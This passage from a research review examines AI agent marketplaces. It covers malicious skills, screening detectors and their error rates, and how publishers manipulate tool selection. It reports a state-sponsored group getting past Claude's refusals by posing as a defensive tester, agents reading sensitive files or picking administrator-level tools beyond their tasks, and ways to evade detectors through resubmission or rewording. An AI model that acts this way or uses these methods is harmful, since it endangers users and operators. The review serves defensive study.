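Three models also ran the same tasks without the skill. A run counted as unsafe if the agent attempted a dangerous action, even when the test environment prevented any real effect. The collection included 139 obviously malicious skills, such as one that offers to set up monitoring software but also instructs the agent to gather passwords and keys. Unsafe runs rose from 2.2% without these skills to 29.5% with them for GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, from 5.8% to 40.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 5.8% to 15.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

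The other 124 skills are acceptable only if the user has clearly authorised what they do. One of them helps to write a guide from a company's internal documents, but sends the text to an outside service. With skills of this kind, the share of unsafe runs rose by 20 to 34 percentage points. Unsafe runs were also common without any skill, at 16.1% for GPT-5.1 Codex Mini and 25.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. In those runs, agents read sensitive files or tested live systems when the task did not call for it, which can cause harm that nobody intended.

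The request usually told the agent to use the skill, so the experiment starts after the point where a recommender would have chosen one. It measures the consequences of a bad choice but not how often a recommender makes one. A ranker that matches descriptions to requests more accurately would not necessarily choose fewer of these skills, because they do provide the useful service they describe. For example, the guide-writing skill is a very good match for a request for a guide.

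### Attackers who need no recommender

A capable attacker can put an agent together without help. Anthropic disclosed a case in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which the law firm Paul, Weiss summarises in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. A Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The group got past Claude's refusals by posing as a cybersecurity company running defensive tests.

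This account mentions no recommender. The group lowered r in the formula with a false story, and it could find or build whatever it needed. In a later study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, that one state-sponsored actor used MCP servers to turn Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, into an autonomous attack platform. An attacker who can connect tool servers to a model has already done the work that a recommender would save.

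The same study suggests that attackers often make their own tools instead of choosing existing ones. Of the 832 accounts, 67.3% used AI to write malware. This figure can't be generalized to all attackers, because Anthropic selected accounts whose activities it could describe in detail and sees only the use of its own models. Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid such monitoring. If they do, Anthropic's sample would tend to understate how much attackers can do on their own.

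Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that most cyber threat groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. In November 2026, the NCSC described attackers pairing automated tools with cheap open models. Such attackers may never visit an agent marketplace, in which case the quality of its ranking would not affect them.

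To include this objection in the formula, let q be the share of people who would have found an equally capable agent anyway. The remaining share, 1 − q, depends on the recommender. In the invented example, the better ranker led to 40 extra completed tasks. If q = 0.9, only 40 × 0.1 = 4 of them are due to the recommender, and the other 36 would have been completed with an agent found elsewhere.

Persistence has a similar effect within the marketplace. Somebody who gets an unsuitable agent can reword the request and try again. If each search had an independent 0.6 chance of finding a capable agent, two searches would find one 84% of the time, compared with 96% if the chance were 0.8. The better ranker's advantage would fall from 20 points to 12, and a third search would reduce it to less than 6. Real searches are not independent, since an agent that the ranker misses once may also be hard to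 find with different wording, but a poor ranking still hinders a determined attacker less than the formula implies.

### People with less skill

The objection is strongest for experts and well-funded groups. For someone who doesn't know which tools an attack requires, or how to connect them to a model, q could be much lower. If 10 of the 40 extra tasks come from skilled attackers with q = 0.9 and 30 come from beginners with q = 0.3, the recommender is responsible for 22 tasks: 1 from the skilled attackers and 21 from the beginners. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate that the recommender's contribution depends mostly on who is searching.

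Beginners seem to benefit from ready-made products. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, which covers the NCSC's assessment, reports that only highly capable states will have the resources to build their own offensive models, while most threat actors will use off-the-shelf ones. ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them* adds that criminals will sell AI-powered attack tools as a service, "providing an uplift to novice actors". A buyer of such a service pays somebody else to choose and assemble the tools. A recommender that covers powerful agents could do some of this work for anyone who can describe what they want.

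The experiments with skills partly fit this view. Zhang and colleagues found that written steps had a more consistent effect on unsafe actions than descriptions did, and beginners lack such steps. However, their agents received the steps and acted alone, so the results don't show how much the skills would help a person. Beginners can also ask a general chatbot which tools to use or follow a published guide, and a general agent that writes its own code may not need a catalogue of tools. As such agents improve, q should rise for beginners as well.

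Beginners may also cause less damage per attempt, because they choose easier targets or don't know what to do with the access they gain. Many small frauds could still add up to serious harm. To compare these frauds with a campaign like GTG-1002's, the formula would need to weight each completed task by the damage it causes, and there is little basis for choosing those weights.

None of these studies measures misuse both with and without a recommender, so they give no estimate of q or of the effect of a better ranking on H. A direct test of the AgentSelect caution would randomly assign volunteers to a better recommender, a worse one or none, and give everyone ordinary web search. The volunteers would pursue the same harmful goals in a sealed copy of a marketplace, and the researchers would compare beginners with experts, with and without a permission check.

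## What agent catalogues contain and how entries are screened

A recommender can only show what is in its catalogue, so the chance f that someone finds an agent capable of harm depends on what publishers have listed as well as on the ranking. An operator can lower f before anyone searches by checking entries and removing some. Operators mostly check for malicious skills, which make up a small and disputed share of public marketplaces, while powerful tools and skills with honest purposes are far more common.

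### From reading to acting

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) reports the largest count of tools, with 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers, all published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, gathered the servers from the code-hosting site GitHub and the registry Smithery. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read data (perception), analyse it (reasoning) or change something outside the agent (action). Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time.

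| Kind of tool | Share of all tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

In the office example, agent A's inventory reader is a perception tool and agent C's remote shell is an action tool. Action tools are about a third of the tools publishers offer, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. For servers published by registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%.

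Much of this growth came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. Stein points out that these are harder to govern than narrow ones. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious use and risk, but a browser tool can fetch either a file the user needs or malware. An operator can't tell from the browser tool's catalogue entry which it will fetch.

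The rise from 27% to 65% is good evidence that people increasingly install tools that can act, but weaker evidence about how often agents use them. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and downloads don't show which tools an agent later called. The calculation also treats each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has two tools that read files and eight that change them, one download adds eight to the count for action tools, even if the agent only ever reads. Servers that run remotely often need no download, so they are missing from the figures. Stein also cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

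To estimate the stakes, Stein matched action tools to the occupations they support and used a US government survey that asks workers how strongly their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Most action tools supported occupations in the middle of this scale, such as computer systems administration. Finance had more tools for high-stakes occupations than this pattern would predict. The collection also had tools for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones, but tools for high-stakes occupations usually did the less critical parts of the work. Medical tools, for example, processed images rather than authorising prescriptions.

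This scale rates the occupation a tool serves, not the tool itself. Agent C's remote shell would probably count as medium-stakes because it helps systems administrators, although it can erase every machine in the office. The small number of tools rated high-stakes therefore doesn't show that catalogues contain few dangerous ones.

Stein looked at payments more closely in a trial monitoring project with UK financial authorities, including the Bank of England. The number of public MCP servers with tools that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many of the newer tools handle cryptocurrency, where payments are harder to reverse and regulators have less oversight. Such listings can alert a regulator before companies report anything. They don't show how much money agents move, so Stein suggests using them to decide whom to interview and which usage data to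 request.

### What marketplace skills can do

Skills cover a similar range of abilities. For *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) profiled 6,309 skills from the marketplaces SkillsMP and ClawHub in July and August 2026. They used a language model to read every file in each skill's folder and list the actions the files would support. Half of the skills could run shell commands. About 35% could read files, 31% could write them, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could use passwords, keys or other credentials. Seven in ten had at least one ability that the researchers considered elevated. A skill directs how the agent uses the access that its user's session already allows, and does not grant any additional access.

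People choosing a skill can see little of this beforehand. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header listed any tools in the "allowed-tools" field, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. The field also cannot express access to credentials. High download counts don't indicate lower risk, and publishers can inflate them. On ClawHub, the share of skills with at least a medium level of exposure or a specific risk finding rose from 62.4% in the lowest download band to 69.6% in the highest. A recommender that favours popular skills would therefore slightly favour powerful ones.

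These figures describe the sample, not the marketplaces as a whole, because Pandey and colleagues left out the most popular skills and those that hardly anyone uses. Three of the five researchers work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and nobody outside the company has evaluated the scanner.

### Counting malicious skills

Most powerful skills are not malicious, but published estimates of the malicious share range from 0.16% to about 17%.

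Koi, a security company, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, the marketplace for the agent program OpenClaw, and found 341 malicious ones, or 11.9% (*ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*). It attributed 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. According to Underhill (2026) in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, the campaign's skills were disguised as cryptocurrency wallets, trading bots and YouTube utilities. Their instructions told users to first install a "prerequisite", which was malware that stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

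In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) screened a much larger collection of 98,380 skills, taken from SkillsMP and Skills.Rest in January 2026. They used pattern matching and a language model to narrow these to 4,287 suspicious candidates, then ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys and recorded what it did. Of the 762 candidates that set off at least one alarm, two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. A single actor had published just over half of the malicious skills. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

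For *MalSkillBench*, a collection for testing detectors, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) gathered 703 malicious skills that attackers had published on ClawHub. Two accounts had published 569 of them (81%). The researchers started with attacks that others had reported, then searched for related skills and more skills from the same accounts. They did not examine a fixed set of skills, so their count doesn't show what share of ClawHub's skills are malicious.

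| Source | Skills examined | Counted as malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | 338 (scanner verdicts) | 5.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | No fixed set | 703 | None |

### Why the rates differ

One attacker who uploads many malicious skills can raise the rate for a whole marketplace, especially a small one. Without the ClawHavoc campaign, Koi's count would be 6 malicious skills out of 2,522, or 0.24%, which is close to Liu and colleagues' figure. ClawHub was also very new. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, reports that the security company Bitdefender found malicious content in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks. These high figures come from a marketplace under attack at a particular time, so they are poor estimates for a larger or older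 one.

The measured rate also depends on the standard of proof. Liu and colleagues counted a skill as malicious only if it misbehaved during a 60-second test, so they describe 157 as a lower bound. They rechecked a tenth of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. If the same share held for all 4,130, there would be about 78 more malicious skills and the rate would rise to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the rechecked candidates contained triggers that had not fired during the test. If many of those were malicious, the true rate would be several times higher.

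Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, later applied a stricter standard of intent to the same 157 skills and judged only 95 clearly malicious. They considered 34 benign and set aside the rest as suspicious or merely risky. On their count, the rate of malicious skills would be about 0.1%. They also removed duplicates from the 703 skills in MalSkillBench, which left 193. Counting listings gives a reasonable idea of how often a user will come across an attack, but greatly overstates how many different attacks exist.

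Some studies count scanner flags without confirming them. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, compared the scanners on ClawHub and Skills.sh, another skill marketplace, and found that they flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills. Five scanners had all checked the same 27,111 skills. At least one flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33.

Holzbauer and colleagues then examined 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged, comparing each skill with the rest of its software project. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. A skill that reads server passwords may look alarming on its own but make sense within a project for managing servers. The result suggests that most flags are false alarms, although an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill. The comparison excluded ClawHub, where Koi had found the most attacks, because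 its skills had no GitHub project to check.

Studies also define harm differently. In the sample from Pandey and colleagues, about a third of the skills with any threat signal were openly published as tools for attacking computer systems. These may be dangerous to other people without deceiving the person who installs them. The 4.9% that Jiang and colleagues reported in HarmfulSkillBench likewise counts skills that help their users harm others. Koi looked for skills that harm the user, as did Liu and colleagues, so the two kinds of figure cannot be used to check each other.

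### How screening works

Marketplaces are too large for people to read every entry. The number of public MCP tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026, according to Stein. Of the MCP servers published in February 2026, 62% showed signs of being written with help from AI coding agents, compared with 6% in January 2025. Marketplaces therefore rely mainly on automated detectors, which fall into three broad types.

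A detector with fixed rules searches a skill's files for patterns associated with attacks, such as code that reads stored passwords. It assigns each match a severity and blocks the skill if the matches are serious enough. ClawHub's own detector, which Yang and colleagues call ClawHub-Mod, works this way. It takes about 0.05 seconds per skill and uses no language model, but it can find only the patterns its developers included.

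Other detectors combine rules with a language model. Cisco's skill-scanner applies its rules and also gives the skill's contents to a model, which reports anything that looks like a threat. The model can add findings or raise their severity ratings, but it cannot remove a rule's finding, so any false alarms from the rules remain. NVIDIA's skillspector uses a model to review all the findings and discards those that the model does not confirm. This removes some false alarms but can also remove correct findings.

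The most elaborate detectors are agents themselves. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard uses tools to open and search a skill's files, compares what they do with the skill's description, and then reviews its findings. It starts with a score of 100 and subtracts points for each problem that remains after this review. The community-made skill-vetter is a skill that guides a coding agent through a similar audit. When Yang and colleagues tested it, the agent could read files but not run code or go online.

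None of these detectors runs the skill it checks. Running a skill can reveal behaviour that is hard to recognise in its text, but only if that behaviour occurs during the trial. Pandey and colleagues used both approaches, inspecting the text and running the skill, on almost all of their 6,309 skills. At least one approach flagged 336 skills as threats, but both flagged only 11 of those. The approaches can complement each other, but they agree too rarely for blocking a skill to require a flag from both.

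### How well six detectors performed

Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The total of 1,477 matches the results for each detector, so the figure of 1,147 in the paper's abstract appears to be a mistake. The skills came from seven datasets, two collected from marketplaces and five made by researchers. For detectors that needed a language model, the team tried Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4. The table gives the result with whichever model had the best overall score.

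| Detector | Type | Used by a marketplace | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub-Mod | Rules | Yes | 92.6% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | No | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner | Rules and model | Yes | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skillspector | Rules and model | Yes | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Agent | Yes | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Agent | No | 7.0% | 6.3% |

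The best detector in use at a marketplace was skill-scanner, which missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of benign ones. The community's skill-vetter did better overall because it raised about a third as many false alarms while missing only slightly more attacks. The two detectors that relied on fixed rules alone performed poorly. ClawHub-Mod never flagged a benign skill but missed nearly all the malicious ones, while skillscan-security caught most attacks but flagged half of the benign skills.

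Adding a language model to a scanner helped considerably. With its rules alone, skill-scanner missed 63.9% of malicious skills and flagged 12.0% of benign ones. A more expensive model was not always better. With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter missed slightly fewer attacks than with Qwen3.6, but it flagged 30.8% of benign skills and cost about 51 cents per skill, compared with about a tenth of a cent with Qwen3.6.

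The same detector can also reach different verdicts about the same skill. Yang and colleagues ran the detectors three times with Qwen3.6. On the skills originally collected by Liu and colleagues, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict at least once for 64.3% of skills and skillspector for 57.4%. Their overall scores changed much less, since new mistakes largely replaced old ones. An attacker may therefore get a rejected skill accepted by submitting it again, unless the marketplace operator keeps track of earlier rejections.

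Detection rates also depend heavily on the test set. Guo and colleagues found that VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, caught 87.9% of the malicious skills from ClawHub but only 21.6% of their full collection. Most of the ClawHub skills delivered ordinary malware, which antivirus programs are designed to recognise. The full collection also included many skills that attack through written instructions. An operator that tested VirusTotal only on past attacks would probably overestimate its ability to catch new ones.

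### Why detectors make mistakes

Legitimate and malicious skills often do the same things. For example, a skill that makes phone calls has to send a key to the phone service to prove that the user has an account. One of the detectors blocked such a skill, clawcall, for sending its key to the company that had issued it. Sending the same key to an unrelated party would be theft. To tell the two apart, a detector has to check whose key it is, where it is going and whether the task requires it.

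Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings that led detectors to flag benign skills. About 36% concerned access to credentials or to settings and files on the user's computer. Another 19% concerned code that an attacker might exploit, but in nearly all cases the code used only local inputs or the detector had misread it. Detectors also flagged poor documentation as deception and files they could not inspect as evidence of an attack. Such skills may need improvement or a closer look, but their publishers did not intend harm.

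Rule-based detectors and those with a language model missed attacks for different reasons. Rule-based detectors mostly failed to recognise the attack, because no rule covered it or because the publisher had written it as ordinary instructions instead of code. Detectors with a language model more often recognised the harmful part but let the skill through, because they gave it too low a severity or classed it during review as harmless or out of scope. This explained 64% to 90% of misses, depending on the detector.

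Some screening mistakes are fairly easy to reduce. Yang and colleagues added guidance to skill-vetter about when to keep a finding and when to accept a sensitive action as part of the task. On new skills from MalSkillBench, the GPT-5.4 version flagged an average of 66 out of 150 benign skills before the change and about 9 afterwards. It also missed fewer attacks. The guidance improved the overall score in eight of nine tests. In the ninth, on a dataset the researchers had not used before, the Qwen3.6 version scored slightly worse.

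### What the error rates mean for a marketplace

A false-alarm rate of 17.8% may sound tolerable, but its effect depends on how many skills are malicious to begin with. If p is the malicious share, m the share of malicious skills that a detector misses and a the share of benign skills that it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a]

The numerator is the share of all skills that are malicious and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are benign but flagged by mistake. Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills and uses skill-scanner, with m = 0.049 and a = 0.178. The table shows the results for the malicious shares found by Liu and colleagues and by Koi.

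| | If 0.16% are malicious | If 11.9% are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 160 | 11,900 |
| Malicious skills caught | 152 | 11,317 |
| Malicious skills missed | 8 | 583 |
| Benign skills flagged | 17,772 | 15,682 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.8% | 42% |

At the lower rate, the detector misses only eight attacks, but more than 99 of every 100 flags are wrong. Checking every flag by hand would take about 3,000 hours at ten minutes each. At the higher rate, a flag is much more likely to be right, but the detector misses 583 malicious skills. How much a flag should count towards rejecting a skill therefore depends on how common malicious skills are in that marketplace.

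Switching to skill-vetter would only partly solve the problem. At the lower rate, where 0.16% of skills are malicious, it would catch 149 malicious skills and flag about 6,300 benign ones, so 2.3% of its flags would be correct. At the higher rate, about two thirds of its flags would be correct. Skill-scanner would have to flag no more than about one in 650 benign skills for half of its flags to be correct at the lower rate.

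Real marketplaces may produce even more false alarms than these calculations assume. Yang and colleagues collected ClawHub's published audit reports and found that 45.8% of about 84,600 skills carried a skillspector warning against installation. In their own tests, skillspector flagged at most 22.2% of benign skills. At the error rates from those tests, about a third of ClawHub's skills would have to be malicious to explain so many warnings. More likely, ordinary skills set off the detector more often than the benign test skills did. The researchers had excluded honest but risky skills from the marketplace samples, and ClawHub may also use different settings.

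When nearly half of all skills carry warnings, users can either avoid many useful skills or learn to ignore the warnings, including the correct ones. An operator could block only the skills with the strongest evidence against them and send weaker flags to a further check, such as the comparison with the surrounding project that Holzbauer and colleagues used. That comparison cost about one cent per case in their test. At that rate, reviewing 18,000 flags would cost around $180, whereas a person would need 3,000 hours. Some attacks would probably still pass both checks.

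### Changes after listing

A check at the time of listing covers only the version the detector read. The publisher can later change the skill, and other people can change outside software it depends on. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 skills that named such software, and 99% of these did not specify an exact version for at least one item. A user who installs one of these skills later may therefore get different code from the code available during the check.

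Some marketplaces list skills without storing them. When a user installs one, the software fetches it from GitHub, so whoever controls the GitHub project decides what the user gets. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that depended on seven abandoned projects whose names somebody else could have taken over. One of these skills had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the names to prevent an attack and advised the marketplaces to distribute their own copies of the skills.

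A change made to a skill after its approval can affect many people at once. In June 2026, a security firm's test skill reached 26,000 agents, according to the firm. An operator can limit the risk by keeping a fixed copy of each approved version and screening every update as if it were a new entry. This protects people who have not yet installed the skill, but removing a bad version from the marketplace does not necessarily remove it from computers that already have it.

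### Powerful skills with honest purposes

Malware screening is meant to stop publishers who deceive users, which excludes agent C because its remote shell works exactly as described. No improvement in malware detection would keep an intruder from finding agent C in the catalogue and using it.

The sample from Pandey and colleagues suggests how large this group is. Their scanner rated 1,621 skills as having high or critical exposure, based on what the skills could reach and how freely an agent might use them. Of these, 315 showed signs of malicious intent and 1,306 did not, so even a perfect malware detector would leave about four fifths of the most exposed skills in the catalogue. To check for missed attacks, the researchers read 140 randomly chosen skills from everything the scanner had called benign, and found no attacks.

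A more accurate malware detector may let through a larger number of powerful skills. Yang and colleagues count it as an error when a detector flags a skill that uses passwords for an honest purpose, so removing that flag improves the detector's score. This is the right way to score a malware detector, since the publisher has done nothing wrong. But an operator who relied on false alarms to keep powerful skills out of the catalogue would lose that protection.

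Pandey and colleagues propose that a marketplace or an independent assessor use each skill's files to profile what it can do, instead of relying on the publisher's own list. They suggest that reviewers start with risky combinations of capabilities. In their sample, 397 skills could both use credentials and send data over the network, and 628 combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. They consider these groups small enough for people to read. In a marketplace of 100,000 skills with the same proportions, however, the groups would contain about 6,300 and 10,000 skills.

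Such a profile could also give a recommender the information about privilege that the rankers in AgentSelect lack. Pandey and colleagues have not built or tested such a system, and their scanner can misjudge what a skill does. A profile also would not determine who may use agent C, or for which tasks.

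## How agents pick among the tools they are shown

Once a search has produced a short list of tools, the agent's language model reads the list and picks one. The model's choice matters even if the recommender has already chosen an agent. Suppose the administrator who wants to find outdated software has received agent C. Its model can use the inventory reader, the network scanner or the remote shell. All three might find the software, but only the shell can also erase a machine. The model may choose badly because of how publishers word their entries, or because it tends to use more powerful tools than a task needs.

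### From a short list to a call

The model usually sees only a tool's definition (its name, description and inputs) before calling it. It can't normally inspect the code or test the tool first, so it relies on text that the publisher wrote.

Small differences in a tool's name can greatly affect how often agents select it. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared two tools that were identical except for a final "1" or "2" in their names and found very different selection rates. One model they tested, Qwen 2.5, also strongly preferred whichever tool came first, so they shuffled the order in their main tests.

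The length of the list matters too. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the number of tools to each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then picked the right tool 93.1% of the time, compared with 87.1% when it always saw five. The difference was larger for medium-difficulty requests where the right tool was listed but not first (76.8% compared with 60.9%). Dai and colleagues had found a sharp drop with 40 tools, but this result suggests even five can be too many.

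### How publishers can influence the choice

Sneh and colleagues tested how much a publisher can gain by rewriting a tool's entry. They took ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and checking email addresses, and found five suitable tools for each. With the original text, a tool's average selection rate was about 20%, as expected if five tools share requests equally. A language model then rewrote one tool's name and description over up to ten rounds, using the tool's selection rate as feedback. The researchers also tried adding the same promotional text to every target tool's description.

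As a defence, they had the agent's model paraphrase all the descriptions in neutral language before choosing a tool. The table shows how often the models picked the promoted tool.

| Model | Original text | Rewritten text | Rewritten, then paraphrased | Fixed promotional text | Fixed text, then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.1% | 81.6% | 48.6% | 68.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 18.9% | 73.6% | 63.3% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
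| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 32.7% | 89.4% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.8% | 48.6% | 30.1% | 56.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 34.3% | 61.2% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 33.9% | 27.2% | 38.1% | 20.4% |

The best-known result, a rise from about 20% to 81%, applies only to DeepSeek. The other models' rates rose to between 34% and 74%. The figures for rewritten text may also be slightly too high, because they use each tool's best round and some of those rounds will have scored well by chance. But the fixed text was not chosen from multiple rounds, and it worked better than the rewritten text on five of the six models.

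Paraphrasing weakened the fixed text much more than the rewritten entries. One likely reason is that it left the tools' names unchanged, which the rewriting had also altered. When the rewriting model could practise against paraphrasing, it recovered part of the lost advantage, and DeepSeek's rate rose from 48.6% to 59.7%.

Sneh and colleagues also considered rejecting entries based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Promotional and ordinary descriptions had almost the same range of perplexity, so a filter using perplexity alone would not have separated them. Promotional descriptions were usually much longer, and the researchers suggest that a filter combining perplexity and length might work.

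In this experiment, all five tools could do the job, so the user still got a weather forecast and the competing publishers were the ones directly harmed. The danger is greater if the promoted tool is malicious or has more authority than the task needs. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) points out that agents usually use a skill's output with little further check on why they selected that skill. False output can then affect the agent's later decisions.

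Publishers can also inflate download counts, as Pandey and colleagues warned, and presumably ratings. Inflated numbers could influence people, or a ranking that uses popularity, but not a model that sees only a tool's definition. For popularity to influence such a model, the publisher would have to claim it in the tool's description. The fixed promotional text included such a claim, but the experiment doesn't show how much the claim contributed.

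### Repeated attempts to mislead the model

A publisher who can see which tools agents use can keep adjusting its entries. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) introduces a test, LLMCert-T, that measures how well agents cope with this. Each trial starts with a request and a collection of 300 ordinary tools. A language model adds five misleading tools, a search picks the ten best matches from the whole collection, and the agent's model chooses one of those ten. In each later round, the language model is shown the agent's last choice and replaces the five misleading tools with new ones. The agent passes the trial only if its choice is acceptable in all ten rounds.

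A choice is acceptable if it meets a given condition, called the specification. The researchers defined five specifications and ran 1,000 trials for each.

For each specification, they report a one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound, the highest true pass rate still reasonably compatible with the results. At that rate, a result as poor as theirs would occur only 5% of the time. For example, agents passed about 180 of the 1,000 trials for distractor selection, which gives a bound of 0.20. A low bound is strong evidence that agents do badly under these conditions, but a high bound doesn't show that they do well.

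The table gives the bounds for Llama 3.1 8B, along with the best result from any of five defences.

| Specification | What the agent must do | Upper bound | With the best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor selection | Choose a suitable tool despite impressive-looking ones that don't do the job | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Top-N saturation | Find and choose a suitable tool among many near-copies | 0.20 | 0.45 |
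| Privilege escalation | Choose a suitable tool without exceeding the user's privilege | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Abstention trigger | Choose a suitable tool despite descriptions that encourage refusal | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Intent shifting | Choose a tool for the actual request and not for a similar one | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Without misleading tools, the model chose a suitable tool 77% of the time. That figure is for a single choice, so comparing it directly with the ten-round results exaggerates the effect of misleading tools. After one round, the bounds were 0.50 for distractor selection and 0.55 for top-N saturation. But the ten-round rule alone can't explain the bounds of 0.20, because the same rule applied in the intent-shifting trials, where the bound was 0.75.

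For privilege escalation, a bound of 0.65 means that agents probably failed at least 35% of trials, but some of those failures were ordinary wrong choices that involved no extra authority. Others were the problem that the specification describes. In one trial, the model was asked to list the user's sent emails and picked an administrator-level tool in four of ten rounds. The tool's description gave a reason for needing administrator rights, which the model apparently accepted without evidence.

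Some failures happened before the model chose a tool. In the top-N saturation trials, near-copies pushed every suitable tool off the short list in 21% of trials after one round and 89% after ten. Yeon and colleagues therefore repeated the distractor test with a suitable tool always on the list. The bound rose from 0.20 to 0.43, but the model still failed more than half of the trials when it could see a suitable tool, so better search alone would not solve the problem.

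The defences included a search that merges near-identical entries, a monitor that flags suspicious wording, and SecAlign, which trains models to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text. The monitor worked best against privilege escalation. The search defence raised the bound for top-N saturation to 0.45, but the bound fell to 0.24 when the misleading tools were designed to get around it.

Cutting misleading tools from five per round to one helped more than any of these defences on the two hardest specifications, with bounds of 0.39 and 0.47. This suggests that marketplaces could benefit from limiting how many entries a publisher can add, although a determined publisher could open more accounts.

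The main tests used four small open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Yeon and colleagues also ran a smaller test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using misleading tools they had prepared against the small models. Gemini's bounds ranged from 0.40 to 0.55, which was better than the 0.32 to 0.39 when the small models faced tools prepared against one another, but it was still easy to mislead.

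### Newer models and exaggerated abilities

More recent models resist many misleading descriptions. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, tested eight models on 120 tasks, each repeated three times. They planted "canary" tools among the real ones. Each canary tool had a flaw that a careful reader could notice or infer. For example, one kind returned outdated data, and another required a key the agent didn't have.

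Claude Opus 4.8 called at least one canary in 11 of its 360 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 34, GPT-5.2 in 110, GPT-4.1 in 155 and Llama 3.1 8B in 162. Newer and more expensive models were not always safer, since Gemini 2.5 Pro called canaries slightly more often than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The six larger models, which ran on their providers' servers, mostly erred by choosing tools whose descriptions exaggerated their abilities. They did this in 21.6% of the runs where such a tool was present. They chose canary tools that didn't mention a required login 9.4% of the time, and the other four kinds of canary less than 3% of the time. In one run, GPT-4.1 was asked to convert five miles to kilometres. It ignored the ordinary converter and called one whose description promised research-grade performance.

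These canaries were much milder than the tools in LLMCert-T, because nobody adjusted them in response to the agent's choices. The low rate for Claude Opus 4.8 is good evidence that it reads descriptions carefully, but not that it could resist a persistent publisher. The canaries also claimed to be more powerful but carried no extra authority.

### Choosing more power than a task needs

Even with honest descriptions, models sometimes choose a tool with too much authority. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, define this precisely. Let p(t) be the privilege of tool t, and let Uᵢ(x) be the set of tools that are sufficient for task x and that the agent has not yet ruled out at step i. Choosing a tool h at that step is over-privileged if

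there is a tool l in Uᵢ(x) with p(l) < p(h).

In the office example, using the remote shell to find outdated software is over-privileged as long as the inventory reader or the scanner could still do the job.

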